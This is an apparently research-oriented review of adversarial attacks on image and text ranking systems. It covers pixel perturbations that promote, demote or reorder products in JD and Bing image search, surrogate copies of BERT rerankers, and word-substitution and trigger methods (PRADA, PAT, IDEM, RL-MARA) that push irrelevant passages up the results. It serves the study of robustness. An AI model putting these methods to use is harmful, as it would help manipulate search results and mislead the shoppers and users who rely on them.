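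Recent work mostly uses simple signals. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, compute a universal pattern that pushes each image's features away from its clean features and from its own caption. They avoid losses tied to one task because the same model may be used for search, captioning or finding objects in a picture, and an attacker often doesn't know which. A ranked list is a signal closely tied to one of these tasks, search. *HV-Attack* (2025) uses a pairwise signal much like the reversed triplet loss. It moves the query image away from its own caption and towards the caption of the least similar image in the database.

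Other attackers perturb an image in the database instead of the query. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) covers systems that retrieve pictures of document pages for a language model to read. The attacker adds one image and raises its similarity to many queries. In *FAIRP* (2026), poisoned images pushed relevant evidence out of the results even when the search used no text. Images prepared for a category of queries also worked, though less well than images prepared for one query. In both papers, the attacker's image has to outrank its competitors for every query it targets. This is a problem about ranked lists, and similarity to the query is only a proxy for rank.

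Evaluation has moved towards ranked lists faster than the attacks have. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) defines a successful attack in terms of the top $k$ results. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) reports success at ranks 1, 5 and 10, because a correct image that loses first place may only have slipped to second or third. Both attacks optimize a contrastive loss, which compares matched with unmatched images and texts. The 2018 study raised the question of whether a loss that weights the top ranks directly would do better on these measures, and that question is still open for current models.

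## Forcing a chosen order on image search results

Most of the attacks in the previous section only had to make image search return any wrong results. A seller usually wants something more specific, such as a product near the top or a rival's product below it. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* covers attacks that move one chosen image, or a few, up or down. A year later, in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to impose a complete order on several images.

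### Moving one image

A seller who can edit a product photo can use it to attack the ranking, which the 2020 paper calls a candidate attack. Someone who controls the picture a shopper searches with can make a query attack instead.

Write $d(q,c)$ for the distance between the features of a query $q$ and an image $c$. For the perturbed image $\tilde c$ to come first, $d(q,\tilde c)<d(q,x)$ has to hold for every other image $x$ in the database $X$. The attack turns each inequality into a hinge term and adds up the terms, over a set $Q$ of queries if there is more than one:

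$$L_{\text{promote}}(\tilde c)=\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{x\in X}\max\big(0,\;d(q,\tilde c)-d(q,x)\big)$$

A term in the loss falls to zero once $\tilde c$ is closer to the query than $x$ is. Swapping the two distances gives the loss for demotion. To lower the loss, the attacker changes pixels in fixed steps within a budget of $\pm\epsilon$, as with the universal patterns.

This loss compares the image with the whole database, but for a single query this adds nothing, because the other images affect only the length of the gradient and each step uses only its sign. The choice of loss similarly hardly mattered to the owner of page C. With several queries, the number of images still ranked above it does matter, because the attack then gives the most weight to the queries for which the image ranks lowest.

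A query attack uses the same inequalities but perturbs the query instead, so it requires $d(\tilde q,c)<d(\tilde q,x)$. Here the other images do affect the direction of the attack.

The researchers tested both attacks on handwritten digits (MNIST), small greyscale pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs of products from eBay (Stanford Online Products). The table shows the chosen image's final position as a percentage of the way down the list. Images to promote started at 50% on average. Images to demote started near the top, at about 2% for item edits and 0.5% for query edits. The budget is a share of the full brightness range.

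| Dataset | Budget | Promotion, item edited | Demotion, item edited | Promotion, query edited | Demotion, query edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 44.6 | 3.4 | 45.2 | 0.9 |
| MNIST | 3% | 33.4 | 6.3 | 35.6 | 1.9 |
| MNIST | 10% | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.4 | 5.6 |
| MNIST | 30% | 2.1 | 93.9 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1% | 36.6 | 5.6 | 39.4 | 2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3% | 19.7 | 15.5 | 21.7 | 5.6 |
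| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 3.7 | 87.2 | 7.1 | 10.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 1.3 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| Online Products | 1% | 0.0 | 99.7 | 4.8 | 54.9 |
| Online Products | 3% | 0.0 | 100.0 | 1.6 | 68.1 |
| Online Products | 6% | 0.0 | 100.0 | 1.1 | 73.8 |

On the product photographs, a 1% change to an image can move it almost to the top or bottom of the list. MNIST needs a change of 30%, which is easy to see. Zhou, Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons for such differences in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021), a longer follow-up on five datasets. Their product photographs have about 150,000 input values, compared with 784 for a digit, which gives an attacker more values to change. Product search is also a harder task, so the network may learn it less well. Both reasons would make real shops more vulnerable than the toy datasets.

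Promotion gets harder as the number of targets grows. With a 1% budget on the product photographs, an edited item reached 0.0 for one query but 2.6 on average for ten. An edited query raised one item to 4.8 but ten items only to 25.8. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that an image can't be close to two queries that are far from each other. Demoting an item for ten queries was nearly as easy as for one (99.3 instead of 99.7), but the researchers had drawn those queries from the item's neighbourhood, so one move took it away from all of them.

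### Keeping the other results in place

A query attack can move the chosen product as planned and still be easy to notice, for example if someone searches with a picture of a lamp and gets shelves and toasters. The 2020 attack therefore adds a penalty to the attacker's own loss. The penalty is the promotion loss of the five other images closest to the original query, multiplied by a weight $\xi$. The next table shows the results on MNIST with a 30% budget, with positions again given as percentages of the way down the list.

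| Weight $\xi$ | Promoted image | Five other results | Demoted image | Five other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 94.1 | 89.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 55.5 | 35.6 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 0.6 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 37.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Without the penalty, demotion pushes the target far down, but the other top results fall almost as far because the attack has moved the query to a different part of the feature space. With a penalty weight of 100, the five results stay near the top and the target falls only to 8.6. The earlier table uses a weight of 1 for promotion and 100 for demotion, so its two query columns are not evidence that demotion is inherently harder.

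The attacker can manipulate rankings more freely with the product photographs. With a 1% budget and the weight at 100, the target fell to 54.9 while the five other results stayed within the top 0.3%.

In their longer follow-up, Zhou and colleagues made the penalty grow exponentially as the other results slip, and allowing larger pixel changes then sometimes weakened the attack. On photographs of cars, demotion reached 10.0 when each pixel could change by 2 of its 255 brightness levels, but only 3.8 when it could change by 8. They explain that larger changes quickly alter what the query seems to show, and the optimization then goes mainly toward pulling the other results back.

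### From an order to a set of inequalities

Small changes in order can be valuable too. Zhou and colleagues note that Taobao's mobile app typically showed four results per page, the first a paid promotion, so a product that moves up one place may reach the first page. They imagine a website that seems to advertise a best-seller, A, but shows a perturbed photograph of it. Shoppers who search with that photograph see the rival products C and B ahead of A, but nothing looks wrong because all three still appear near the top.

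Suppose the original order is A, B, C, D, E and the attacker wants A, E, D, C, B. The perturbed query has to satisfy the chain

$$d(\tilde q,A)<d(\tilde q,E)<d(\tilde q,D)<d(\tilde q,C)<d(\tilde q,B)$$

A chain of five contains ten pairwise inequalities. In general, if $c_{p_1},\dots,c_{p_k}$ are the $k$ candidates in the order the attacker wants, there are $k(k-1)/2$ inequalities, and the loss is

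$$L_{\text{order}}(\tilde q)=\sum_{i<j}\max\big(0,\;d(\tilde q,c_{p_i})-d(\tilde q,c_{p_j})\big)$$

This loss has the form of a triplet loss without a margin. The attacker adds the promotion loss for all $k$ candidates, again with a weight $\xi$, because otherwise they might end up in the right order but far down the results. The attacker wants a specific ranked list, but the loss compares candidates in pairs and gives every pair the same weight, whether it concerns first place or last.

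Imposing a full order is much harder than promoting one image. Five images have 120 possible orders, of which 24 put a given image first and only one is the order the attacker wants. For each pair, the query must be on the correct side of a boundary halfway between the two images in feature space. Putting one image ahead of the other four involves four of these boundaries, while a full order involves all ten. When a seller edits a single item to promote it, moving it closer to the query always helps. In an order attack, moving the query to correct one pair may reverse another.

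Some orders are impossible. If three images lie on a straight line in feature space, the middle one can never be the farthest from the query, wherever the query is. Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Permutations of point sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$*, discuss a theorem by Good and Tideman that gives the largest number of orders a moving viewpoint can produce. Let $s(n,j)$ count the permutations of $n$ things that have exactly $j$ cycles. The maximum for $n$ points in $d$ dimensions is then

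$$\sum_{j=n-d}^{n}s(n,j)$$

Five points can be put in at most 11 orders on a line, 46 in a plane, 96 in three dimensions, and all 120 in four or more dimensions. Image features usually have hundreds of dimensions, so by the formula even 25 images could be put in any order, unless some are duplicates or happen to line up. But the theorem assumes the viewpoint can be anywhere, and the attacker can only reach the points that a small pixel change produces.

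Zhou and colleagues took the top 5, 10 or 25 results for each query and chose a random target order for them. They measured success with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs in the desired order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for a complete reversal and 0 on average before the attack. These are the white-box results, with budgets in brightness levels out of 255.

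| Images to order | Fashion-MNIST, 2 levels | Fashion-MNIST, 16 levels | Online Products, 2 levels | Online Products, 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.286 | 0.599 | 0.396 | 0.481 |
| 10 | 0.184 | 0.399 | 0.263 | 0.398 |
| 25 | 0.063 | 0.149 | 0.125 | 0.200 |

A correlation of 0.6 means that 80% of the pairs are in the desired order, and 0.2 means 60%, compared with 50% by chance. Longer lists lower the correlation but not the total amount of reordering. At 16 levels on the product photographs, the attack put about 2 more pairs in the desired order than chance would for 5 images, and about 30 more for 25.

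Much of the difficulty on the product photographs comes from keeping the images visible. Without the penalty, the correlation for five images was 0.93, but their average position fell to about 974, with a budget of either 2 or 4 levels (the paper's tables disagree). At 4 levels, a moderate penalty gave a correlation of 0.60 at an average position of 7.5, and the stronger penalty used for the table gave 0.45 at 4.9. An attacker willing to let the products slip a few places could therefore control their order better than in the main results.

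On Fashion-MNIST, however, removing the penalty raised the result for 25 images at 16 levels only from 0.149 to 0.189. Zhou and colleagues suspect that similar clothes are so close together in feature space that even the smallest possible step, one brightness level per pixel, reorders the list. Better optimization might help with long lists. In image classification, *QuadAttack* (2023) uses quadratic programming to impose an order on a classifier's top labels, and extended the longest successful orders from 10 labels to 20.

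The order attack did not transfer to other networks. For five images on Fashion-MNIST, perturbations reached correlations of 0.27 to 0.41 on the network they were made for and between −0.014 and 0.020 on others, including networks with the same architecture but a different random initialization. Promotions in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* partly transferred. On MNIST, an edited item that started at 50 reached 24 to 35 on other networks. However, that test allowed a 30% change per pixel and the order test less than 2%, so the difference may come as much from the size of the allowed change as from the attack's goal.

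### Rank correlation as a signal

If perturbations don't transfer, the attacker has to learn from the target's own results. Even if the target returns only a list of products, the attacker can compute the list's rank correlation with the chosen order and try to raise it.

With five products, swapping two neighbours leaves nine pairs right and one wrong, so the correlation falls from 1 to (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Swapping the first two products lowers the correlation as much as swapping the last two, although the seller at the top would care much more about the first swap. The correlation can take only eleven values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so it has flat stretches, like nDCG.

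Search engines also cut the list off, commonly at 50 results. Zhou and colleagues count every pair with a missing product as wrong. Suppose five products are in the right order, but the last one slips from position 50 to position 51. The correlation over the full ranking would still be 1, but four of the ten pairs now contain a missing product, so the attacker's score is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. The score would be the same if the product had dropped to position 5,000. With two products missing the score is at most −0.4, with three at most −0.8, and with four or five it is always −1. At that point the attacker usually learns nothing from small changes to the query. The attack therefore starts from the unmodified query instead of a random perturbation, which might push all the products out of the returned results before the search begins.

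The researchers compared five ways of searching for a perturbation, each limited to 1,000 queries. The two best, NES and SPSA, submit many slightly different versions of the query and estimate from the scores which pixel changes help. Searching over a coarse 32-by-32 grid instead of every pixel also helped on the product photographs, raising the correlation for NES from 0.19 to 0.28 with five products and 4 levels.

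Here are the NES results for five products as the budget grows. Positions count from 0, so the average position starts at 2.

| Budget | Correlation, full ranking visible | Average position, full ranking visible | Correlation, top 50 visible | Correlation, top 5 visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 0.254 | 3.4 | 0.247 | 0.185 |
| 4 levels | 0.283 | 15.6 | 0.283 | 0.139 |
| 8 levels | 0.325 | 163.0 | 0.246 | 0.076 |
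| 16 levels | 0.368 | 1,278.7 | 0.152 | 0.030 |

A larger perturbation budget helps when the attacker can see all the results. When only the top 50 are visible, the best budget is 4 levels, and when only the top 5 are visible, it is the smallest one tested. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the decline must come from the search, which changes the query so much that the products drop out of the visible results. With 50 visible results, however, SPSA's correlation rose slowly from 0.241 at 2 levels to 0.303 at 16, so the harm from a larger budget depends partly on the search method.

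The attacks rarely put all five images in the desired order. With SPSA, 4 levels and 50 visible results, they did so in 106 of 1,000 attempts on Fashion-MNIST and 66 of 1,000 on the product photographs. About 8 in 1,000 random target orders would match the original order without any attack.

### JD SnapShop and Bing

Zhou and colleagues then tried the attack on two commercial services, the Chinese retailer JD's image search and Microsoft's Bing Visual Search. JD returned 50 products per search and allowed 500 searches per user per day. It also returned similarity scores, but the researchers ignored them to make the test harder.

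In their main demonstration, they searched JD with a picture of traditional Chinese clothing and aimed for the order A, E, D, C, B from the earlier example. The correlation started at −0.2, since six of the ten pairs had to flip, and reached 1 after 200 queries, or about three minutes. No pixel changed by more than one brightness level. The adjustment was fine enough to put E, D, C and B in order with less than 0.01 between consecutive scores (0.590, 0.583, 0.576 and 0.572), which the researchers had ignored.

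A broader test used random product photographs, random target orders and only 100 queries per attempt. The table gives the average correlations, each calculated from 93 to 204 attempts.

| Service | Budget | 5 products | 10 products | 25 products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JD SnapShop | 1 level | 0.390 | 0.187 | 0.039 |
| Bing Visual Search | 8 levels | 0.452 | 0.152 | 0.001 |

For five products, these averages mean that about 70% of the pairs on JD and 73% on Bing were in the desired order. For 25 products, the attack had almost no effect on JD and none on Bing. Individual attempts with five products on JD varied widely, from −0.6 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.37. Scores for random target orders already have a standard deviation of about 0.41 before any attack, so the attack seems to raise the average without making the outcome much more predictable. It probably works best when the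 target order is already close to the original.

The services differed in how much change they tolerated. On JD, a random search with a budget of 16 levels pushed almost all of the five chosen products out of the top 50. With 4 levels, only one to three usually remained. With 2 levels, nearly all remained but their order changed noticeably, and with 1 level the first result seldom moved. Bing's results hardly changed with 1 level, possibly because Bing processes images differently before searching.

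The attack also fails when products have identical scores. In a JD search for a deep learning textbook, the 27th to 50th results all had the same similarity score, and the attack could not change their order. Sellers often reuse the same product photograph, and copies with the same features remain equally far from the query however the attacker perturbs it.

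## Copying a text ranker from the results it returns

An attacker can change a pixel by one brightness level and see how a ranked list of products changes. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because the attacker has to replace one word with another, and many replacements spoil the sentence. Attackers of text search therefore usually first train a surrogate on the target's ranked results, as in rank distillation for images, and use it to choose which words to change.

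Most of the targets are rerankers built on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, or on similar models. Such a reranker takes a query and a page together as input and gives the pair one score, but the attacker sees only each page's position in the results. Most of the experiments use MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of real Bing queries with 8.8 million short passages and 3.2 million longer documents.

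### From a ranked list to training pairs

A list of ten results contains 45 ordered pairs. An attacker who trains on all of them loses no information, because the pairs determine the order of the list (the nine pairs of neighbours would be enough). An attacker who instead labels the top three results relevant and the other seven irrelevant keeps only the pairs with one result from each group, which makes 3 × 7 = 21. This loses the other 24 pairs, 3 within the top group and 21 within the rest. The remaining pairs are consistent with 30,240 of the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten results.

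*PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) copies a BERT reranker by splitting its results into a top group and the rest. The split comes from pseudo-relevance feedback, an old search technique that assumes the top results are relevant. The copy is trained with a hinge loss with a margin of 1, on pairs made of one document from each group. Wu and colleagues took 100 results per query and treated only the first as relevant, because most queries in MS MARCO have a single relevant document. This keeps 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs. It seems an odd choice for copying a search engine, though it makes sense for training one. The attack targets documents at positions 11 to 100, and the training pairs contain nothing about how the BERT reranker orders those documents among themselves.

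Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Order-Disorder*, kept more of the returned order. For each query, they took the top 25 passages and four lower ones, and formed all 300 pairs within the top 25 and the 100 pairs between the two groups. Their copy has two outputs per passage, and its loss simplifies to RankNet's, with the difference between the two outputs as the passage's score. Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, used all 406 pairs among the top 29 results, with the hinge loss.

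The surrogate in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* is a harder case to classify. Its loss sets the top result against all the others at once, and also against results for other queries:

$$L_{\text{copy}}=-\log\frac{\tilde f(q,d^+)}{\tilde f(q,d^+)+\sum_{d^-}\tilde f(q,d^-)}$$

where $d^+$ is the top result and $d^-$ stands for any other. The researchers call it pairwise. If $\tilde f$ stands for the exponential of a score, as is usual in formulas of this kind, it is the ListNet loss with all the target probability on one document. The information it takes from the list is still only which result came first.

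| Attack | Results used per query | Comparisons kept | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 100 | 99 | Hinge, on pairs |
| *Order-Disorder* | Top 25 and 4 lower ones | 400 | RankNet, on pairs |
| Chen and colleagues | Top 29 | 406 | Hinge, on pairs |
| Dense retrieval, long documents | 100 | 99, plus results for other queries | One against many |

Attackers could train the copy on the returned list without breaking it up, because ListMLE, from the first section, needs only an order. Each of these attacks uses only one loss to copy the target, so the results don't show whether a copy trained on whole lists would be better.

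### How closely the copies agree with their targets

Liu, Kang and colleagues checked their copies in two ways. The simpler one is the share of the target's top ten that also appears in the copy's top ten. The other is rank-biased overlap, or RBO. If $A_k$ is the share of results that the two lists have in common in their first $k$ places, then

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{k\ge1}p^{\,k-1}A_k$$

They set $p$ to 0.7. Although their lists have 1,000 passages, this value puts 97% of the weight on the first ten places. Swapping the top two results in an otherwise identical list lowers RBO from 1 to 0.70, and reversing the first ten lowers it to 0.11. The top-ten overlap stays at 100% in both cases because it measures only whether the copy finds the right passages, while RBO also measures whether it puts them in the right order.

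The targets were BERT-Large and MiniLM, a smaller model that ranks better. All the copies used BERT-Base. Some started from the general language model, and others first learned to rank from public data, either Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, or a sample of MS MARCO. The table shows both measures as percentages.

| Target | First training | Top-ten overlap | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|
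| BERT-Large | None | 66.1 | 58.6 |
| BERT-Large | Natural Questions | 71.3 | 63.0 |
| BERT-Large | MS MARCO | 72.1 | 65.2 |
| MiniLM | None | 70.9 | 61.3 |
| MiniLM | Natural Questions | 77.0 | 66.1 |
| MiniLM | MS MARCO | 77.2 | 66.4 |

Starting with a competent ranker raises overlap by about 5 or 6 points, and it hardly matters whether the public data resembles the target's. These figures come from only 43 queries, so one point of overlap is about four passages.

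Whether 77% is good depends on how well two ordinary models agree. Liu, Kang and colleagues report an overlap of 75.3% and an RBO of 64.4% for two models that differ only in their random seed. By that standard, the copies of MiniLM agree with it as well as two training runs agree with each other. Elsewhere, however, they describe the same two figures as the agreement between a model trained on MS MARCO labels and BERT-Large. If that description is right, a model that had never seen BERT-Large's results matched its top ten better than any of the copies did.

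A copy that shares its target's architecture and settings is a safer point of comparison. It reached an overlap of 77.7% and an RBO of 84.7%. The copies of MiniLM come close to that overlap, but their RBO is far lower, which means they return most of the right passages but get much less of the order right.

Two decent rankers will put many of the same passages at the top, so much of the agreement between a copy and its target would exist without copying. The copy of MiniLM shares 77.0% of its top ten with MiniLM, while a copy of BERT-Large, which was not trained on MiniLM's results, shares 68.4%. When BERT-Large is the target, its own copy shares 71.3% and the copy of MiniLM shares 68.6%. Training on the target's lists therefore added 3 to 9 points.

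More pairs per query didn't clearly help either. Liu, Kang and colleagues also tried about 1,000 pairs instead of 400, with each extra pair combining a high-ranked result and a lower one. In 12 set-ups with MiniLM as the target, using 1,000 pairs raised the overlap in eight and lowered RBO in ten. They suspect that the extra pairs were too easy. That fits the results, since such pairs teach the copy which passages belong near the top but not how to order them. It's also some evidence that splitting results into relevant and irrelevant discards useful pairs, although nobody here tested PRADA's split against the full set.

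Other studies report only how accurate the copy is as a search engine. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, whose RL-MARA method mixes edits of different sizes, copied three rerankers on two collections. The copies' mean reciprocal rank was 2.0 to 3.1 points below the targets' (for BERT on MS MARCO, 35.4 compared with 38.5). But mean reciprocal rank measures agreement with human labels, and two models can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. In *Order-Disorder*, the copy of BERT-Large that started from Natural Questions was 0.9 points less accurate than its target, and the corresponding copy of MiniLM was 1.4 points less accurate, yet the BERT-Large copy had clearly less overlap with its target than the MiniLM copy had with its own.

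### Replacing words and checking each replacement

PRADA promotes a document by swapping words for synonyms. The attacker computes a loss on the copy that compares the document with every other result, finds the words with the largest gradients (up to 50 in a long document and 20 in a short passage), and moves those words' vectors to lower the loss. For each word, the attacker then substitutes the synonym nearest to the moved vector and submits the edited document to the target. The attacker keeps the swap only if the document's position improves.

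The attack loss is pairwise, but only one document changes, so the competing documents again affect the gradient's length and not its direction. Document pairs matter when training the copy, but hardly at all when attacking with it.

Wu and colleagues count any improvement in position as a success. By that measure, they succeeded with 96.7% of long documents, changing 4.0% of the words, and with 91.4% of short passages. Their tests with parts of the method removed show that little of this success depends on the copied ranker.

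| Version | Long documents | Short passages |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 96.7% | 91.4% |
| Random words instead of those with large gradients | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| Random direction instead of the copy's gradient | 94.7% | 90.2% |
| No synonym step and no check on the target | 39.6% | 47.8% |
| The same, with a random direction | 5.8% | 10.6% |

When the attacker tests every swap on the live system, replacing the copy's gradient with a random direction lowers the success rate by only 1 or 2 points. Without that check, the gradient raises the success rate from 5.8% to 39.6%. An attacker who can run the check mostly needs a list of synonyms and time to test them. The copy becomes valuable when the attacker has to submit an edit without trying it first. Wu and colleagues do not report how well their copy agrees with the target, though that agreement may not matter much for this attack.

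### Writing a trigger on the copy alone

The attack in *Order-Disorder*, called PAT, doesn't test its edits on the target. It adds a short text, or trigger, of six words to the front of an irrelevant passage. The attacker writes the trigger one word at a time. At each step the copy's gradient shifts a language model's predictions towards words that would help the passage beat an "anchor" made of the top three results. A search then keeps the ten best beginnings, scored by

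$$s(q,t)+0.1\,\log P(t)+0.8\,f_{\text{next}}(p,t)$$

where $s(q,t)$ is the copy's score for trigger $t$, $P(t)$ is the probability of the text under the language model, and $f_{\text{next}}$ is an estimate of how well the trigger fits passage $p$. The anchor, like the rivals in PRADA, can't change which way a step points, but the search also gives a bonus to words that appear in it.

One user asked about a volcano's eruption type, spelling the volcano's name "pavolf". A passage on the French and Indian War appeared at position 998, presumably because it mentions the war's "eruption into a worldwide conflict". Adding the trigger "is known as torvolf" moved the passage to position 65.

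Liu, Kang and colleagues attacked the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 passages for each of 100 queries. Against MiniLM, 92.2% of the passages rose, but only 15.2% reached the top 100. The larger figures in the paper's introduction, nearly 98% and nearly 40%, match a version of the attack without the two terms that keep the text readable. The share of passages that rose at all is a nearly useless measure for passages at the very bottom. HotFlip, an older gradient method, raised 75.2% of them, but by an average of only 12 places out of 1,000.

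The next table shows each copy's overlap with the target and the share of passages that reached the target's top 100. Both copies started from Natural Questions.

| Trigger written on a copy of | Overlap with BERT-Large | Top 100 in BERT-Large | Overlap with MiniLM | Top 100 in MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 71.3% | 21.6% | 68.4% | 6.0% |
| MiniLM | 68.6% | 19.4% | 77.0% | 15.2% |

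For each target, the closer copy gave the stronger attack. The benefit was larger for MiniLM, where the copies also differed more in overlap. But overlap can't be used to predict attack strength from one target to another. At about 68% overlap, the attack result was 6.0% for MiniLM and 19.4% for BERT-Large, so BERT-Large is easier to fool.

*Order-Disorder* also roughly compares pointwise and pairwise surrogates. Liu, Kang and colleagues trained one model of each kind on the same MS MARCO data, without using the target's results, and used both to attack MiniLM. With the pointwise model, they used an earlier method that writes "semantic collisions", irrelevant text that a model scores as relevant. With the pairwise model, they used PAT. The natural-sounding collisions brought 2.8% of passages into the top 50, and PAT brought 2.4%. Switching to a copy trained on MiniLM's own lists made a much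 larger difference, raising PAT's figure to 10.2%. The two methods differ in more than the surrogate, so the first two figures don't prove that pointwise and pairwise training are equally good.

Plain keyword stuffing works at least as well as any of these attacks. Putting the query itself in front of the passage moved 89.8% of passages into MiniLM's top 100. PAT's advantage is that its triggers are harder to notice. Three annotators judged 70% of passages with PAT triggers normal, compared with 10% of those that began with the query.

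### Practising on the copy

RL-MARA uses the copy to train an attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. One network labels every word of a document for a word, phrase or sentence edit, or for none. A second network picks edits one after another until they add up to 25 words. If an edit lowers the copy's score for the document, the reward is −1. Otherwise it is

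$$r_t=\frac{f_s(q,d_t)-f_s(q,d_{t-1})}{|p_t|}+0.2\,r_{\text{nat}}$$

where $f_s$ is the copy's score, $d_t$ is the document after edit $t$, $|p_t|$ is the number of words in the edit, and $r_{\text{nat}}$ is ChatGPT's rating of how natural the text is. The division stops the attacker from preferring whole sentences just because they move the score further.

Positions alone would be too coarse to serve as a reward, because an edit can change a text's score without changing its position. The copy is trained only on the order of results, but it returns a continuous score, so the attacker can see progress that doesn't change the target's ranking.

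Liu, de Rijke and colleagues compared the methods with the same limit of 25 words on the five lowest-ranked of 100 documents per query. RL-MARA brought 36.9% of them into the top ten of a BERT reranker, compared with 18.3% for PAT and 9.6% for PRADA. Against a reranker trained on ChatGPT's rankings, RL-MARA still reached 34.3%. All the methods rely on a similar copy of the ranker, so the differences between them reflect how they edit documents more than the supervision they use.

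### When the attacker has few results to learn from

The copies so far come from thousands of queries. Chen and colleagues asked what happens with fewer, and trained three surrogates for MiniLM. The first used its results for 6,837 queries and the second its results for 200. The third used none, only Natural Questions. (The paper's appendix gives 81,200 training pairs for the first and 2.77 million for the second. These must be the wrong way round, since 406 pairs for each of 200 queries make 81,200 and 406 for each of 6,837 make about 2.78 million.)

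Their own attack, IDEM, relies much less on the copy, using it only to help choose among finished sentences. The attacker puts the query before the document, with the words "It is known that" and a blank between them. BART, a language model that fills in gaps, then generates up to 500 connecting sentences of at most 12 words each. The attacker tries each one at every position between the document's own sentences. BERT scores how well the sentence fits its surroundings, the copy scores the relevance of the whole modified document, and the attacker keeps the version with the highest weighted sum of the two scores.

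The table shows how well each surrogate agreed with the target and what share of passages from positions 51 to 100 each attack moved into the top ten. The Brittle-BERT attack inserts up to 12 words or fragments chosen only for their effect on rank.

| Surrogate's training data | Top-ten overlap | RBO | IDEM | Brittle-BERT | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results for 6,837 queries | 73.1% | 66.2% | 87.4% | 81.3% | 30.6% | 3.5% |
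| Results for 200 queries | 41.0% | 31.2% | 74.8% | 33.2% | 8.5% | 1.4% |
| Natural Questions only | 27.3% | 37.6% | 65.3% | 43.4% | 2.7% | 1.9% |

BM25, a standard formula that counts matching words, shares 22.8% of its top ten with the target, MiniLM. The surrogate trained without any of the target's results is barely closer to MiniLM than BM25 is, although it had the most training pairs of the three (3.72 million).

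PAT loses most of its effect with a worse copy, while IDEM keeps about three quarters. IDEM probably holds up better because BART's sentences already contain the query's words. In one example, for a query about the age at which a baby can ride in a carrier on someone's back, IDEM added "A child of any age can wear shoes with a sling", and the passage rose from position 88 to 9. This is in effect keyword stuffing in a grammatical sentence, and a crude copy is enough to identify sentences like this. On the same passage, PAT with the Natural Questions surrogate generated a trigger about carrying twenty cents, and the passage fell to 107.

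Brittle-BERT did better with the Natural Questions surrogate than with the 200-query copy, although the copy had higher overlap. The Natural Questions surrogate had higher RBO. Overlap is the better guide for PAT and IDEM, and RBO is the better guide for Brittle-BERT and PRADA, so an attacker cannot rely on either measure to decide which surrogate to use.

Rerankers like MiniLM tend to give extra weight to the start of a text. With a limit of 100 candidate sentences, IDEM placed its sentence at the beginning of the passage in 83.9% of cases with the best copy, 74.1% with the 200-query copy and 22.3% with the Natural Questions surrogate. A copy seems to learn this bias from just 200 queries, long before it can reproduce a results page, though the bias may be common to models trained on MS MARCO rather than specific to the target.

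Chen and colleagues did not try training a surrogate on Natural Questions first and then on the 200 queries. In *Order-Disorder*, public data improved the surrogates even when they had thousands of the target's lists to learn from, and it would probably help more when there are few. The 200-query result may therefore overstate how hard the attack is.

### Getting past the first stage

Attacks on rerankers can make a document less likely to get through the first-stage search. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* took documents edited with PRADA, a reranker attack, and ran them back through the first stage, which keeps 100 documents. PRADA had moved 96.7% of them up in the reranker's ranking, but the first stage dropped 38.6%. For PAT, another reranker attack, it dropped 22.1%. The reranker reads the query and the document together and can respond to a single matching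 word, while a dense retriever turns the whole document into one vector without seeing the query.

Copying the first-stage retriever is harder because the attacker sees only the reranker's ordering, so the copy has to learn the retriever's behaviour from that. Even so, the attack was nearly as strong with the copy as with the retriever itself, as noted in the first section.

In MCARA, unlike in PRADA and PAT, the retrieved documents affect the direction of the attack. The method groups their vectors into 5 or 10 clusters, then moves different versions of the target document's vector towards the cluster centres and away from neighbours that the search left out. The loss uses the retrieved documents in place of the query.

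The researchers also ran the older attacks against the retriever, using a mix of easy and hard long documents. PAT, which used the top result as its anchor, got 43.1% of them into the first 100 results. PRADA, which compared the document with all the retrieved ones, got 50.9%, and MCARA got 69.9%. The researchers suggest that PRADA beats PAT because it draws on more of the list. That is plausible, but the size of the edits could also matter, since PAT adds 10 words while PRADA and MCARA replace up to 50. MCARA also takes its replacement words from the retrieved documents. Randomly inserting words from the query got 61.1%, more than PAT or PRADA.

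Fooling the first-stage model doesn't reliably fool the reranker, either. The documents that MCARA pushed into the top 100 had an average rank of 78.6 after reranking, and only 2.1% reached the top ten. An attacker who wants users to see a document needs one text that fools both models.

### Scores give an order, but an order does not give scores

A copy trained on ranked lists returns scores, but it can't recover the target's own scores. Suppose the target gave A, B and C whole-number scores from 1 to 10, and the attacker sees only the order A, B, C. Any of 120 combinations would produce that order, including 10, 9, 8 and 10, 2, 1. A small edit to B might move it above A in the first case but would almost certainly fail in the second. Training on pairs can't distinguish these cases, because the loss only requires A to score higher than B.

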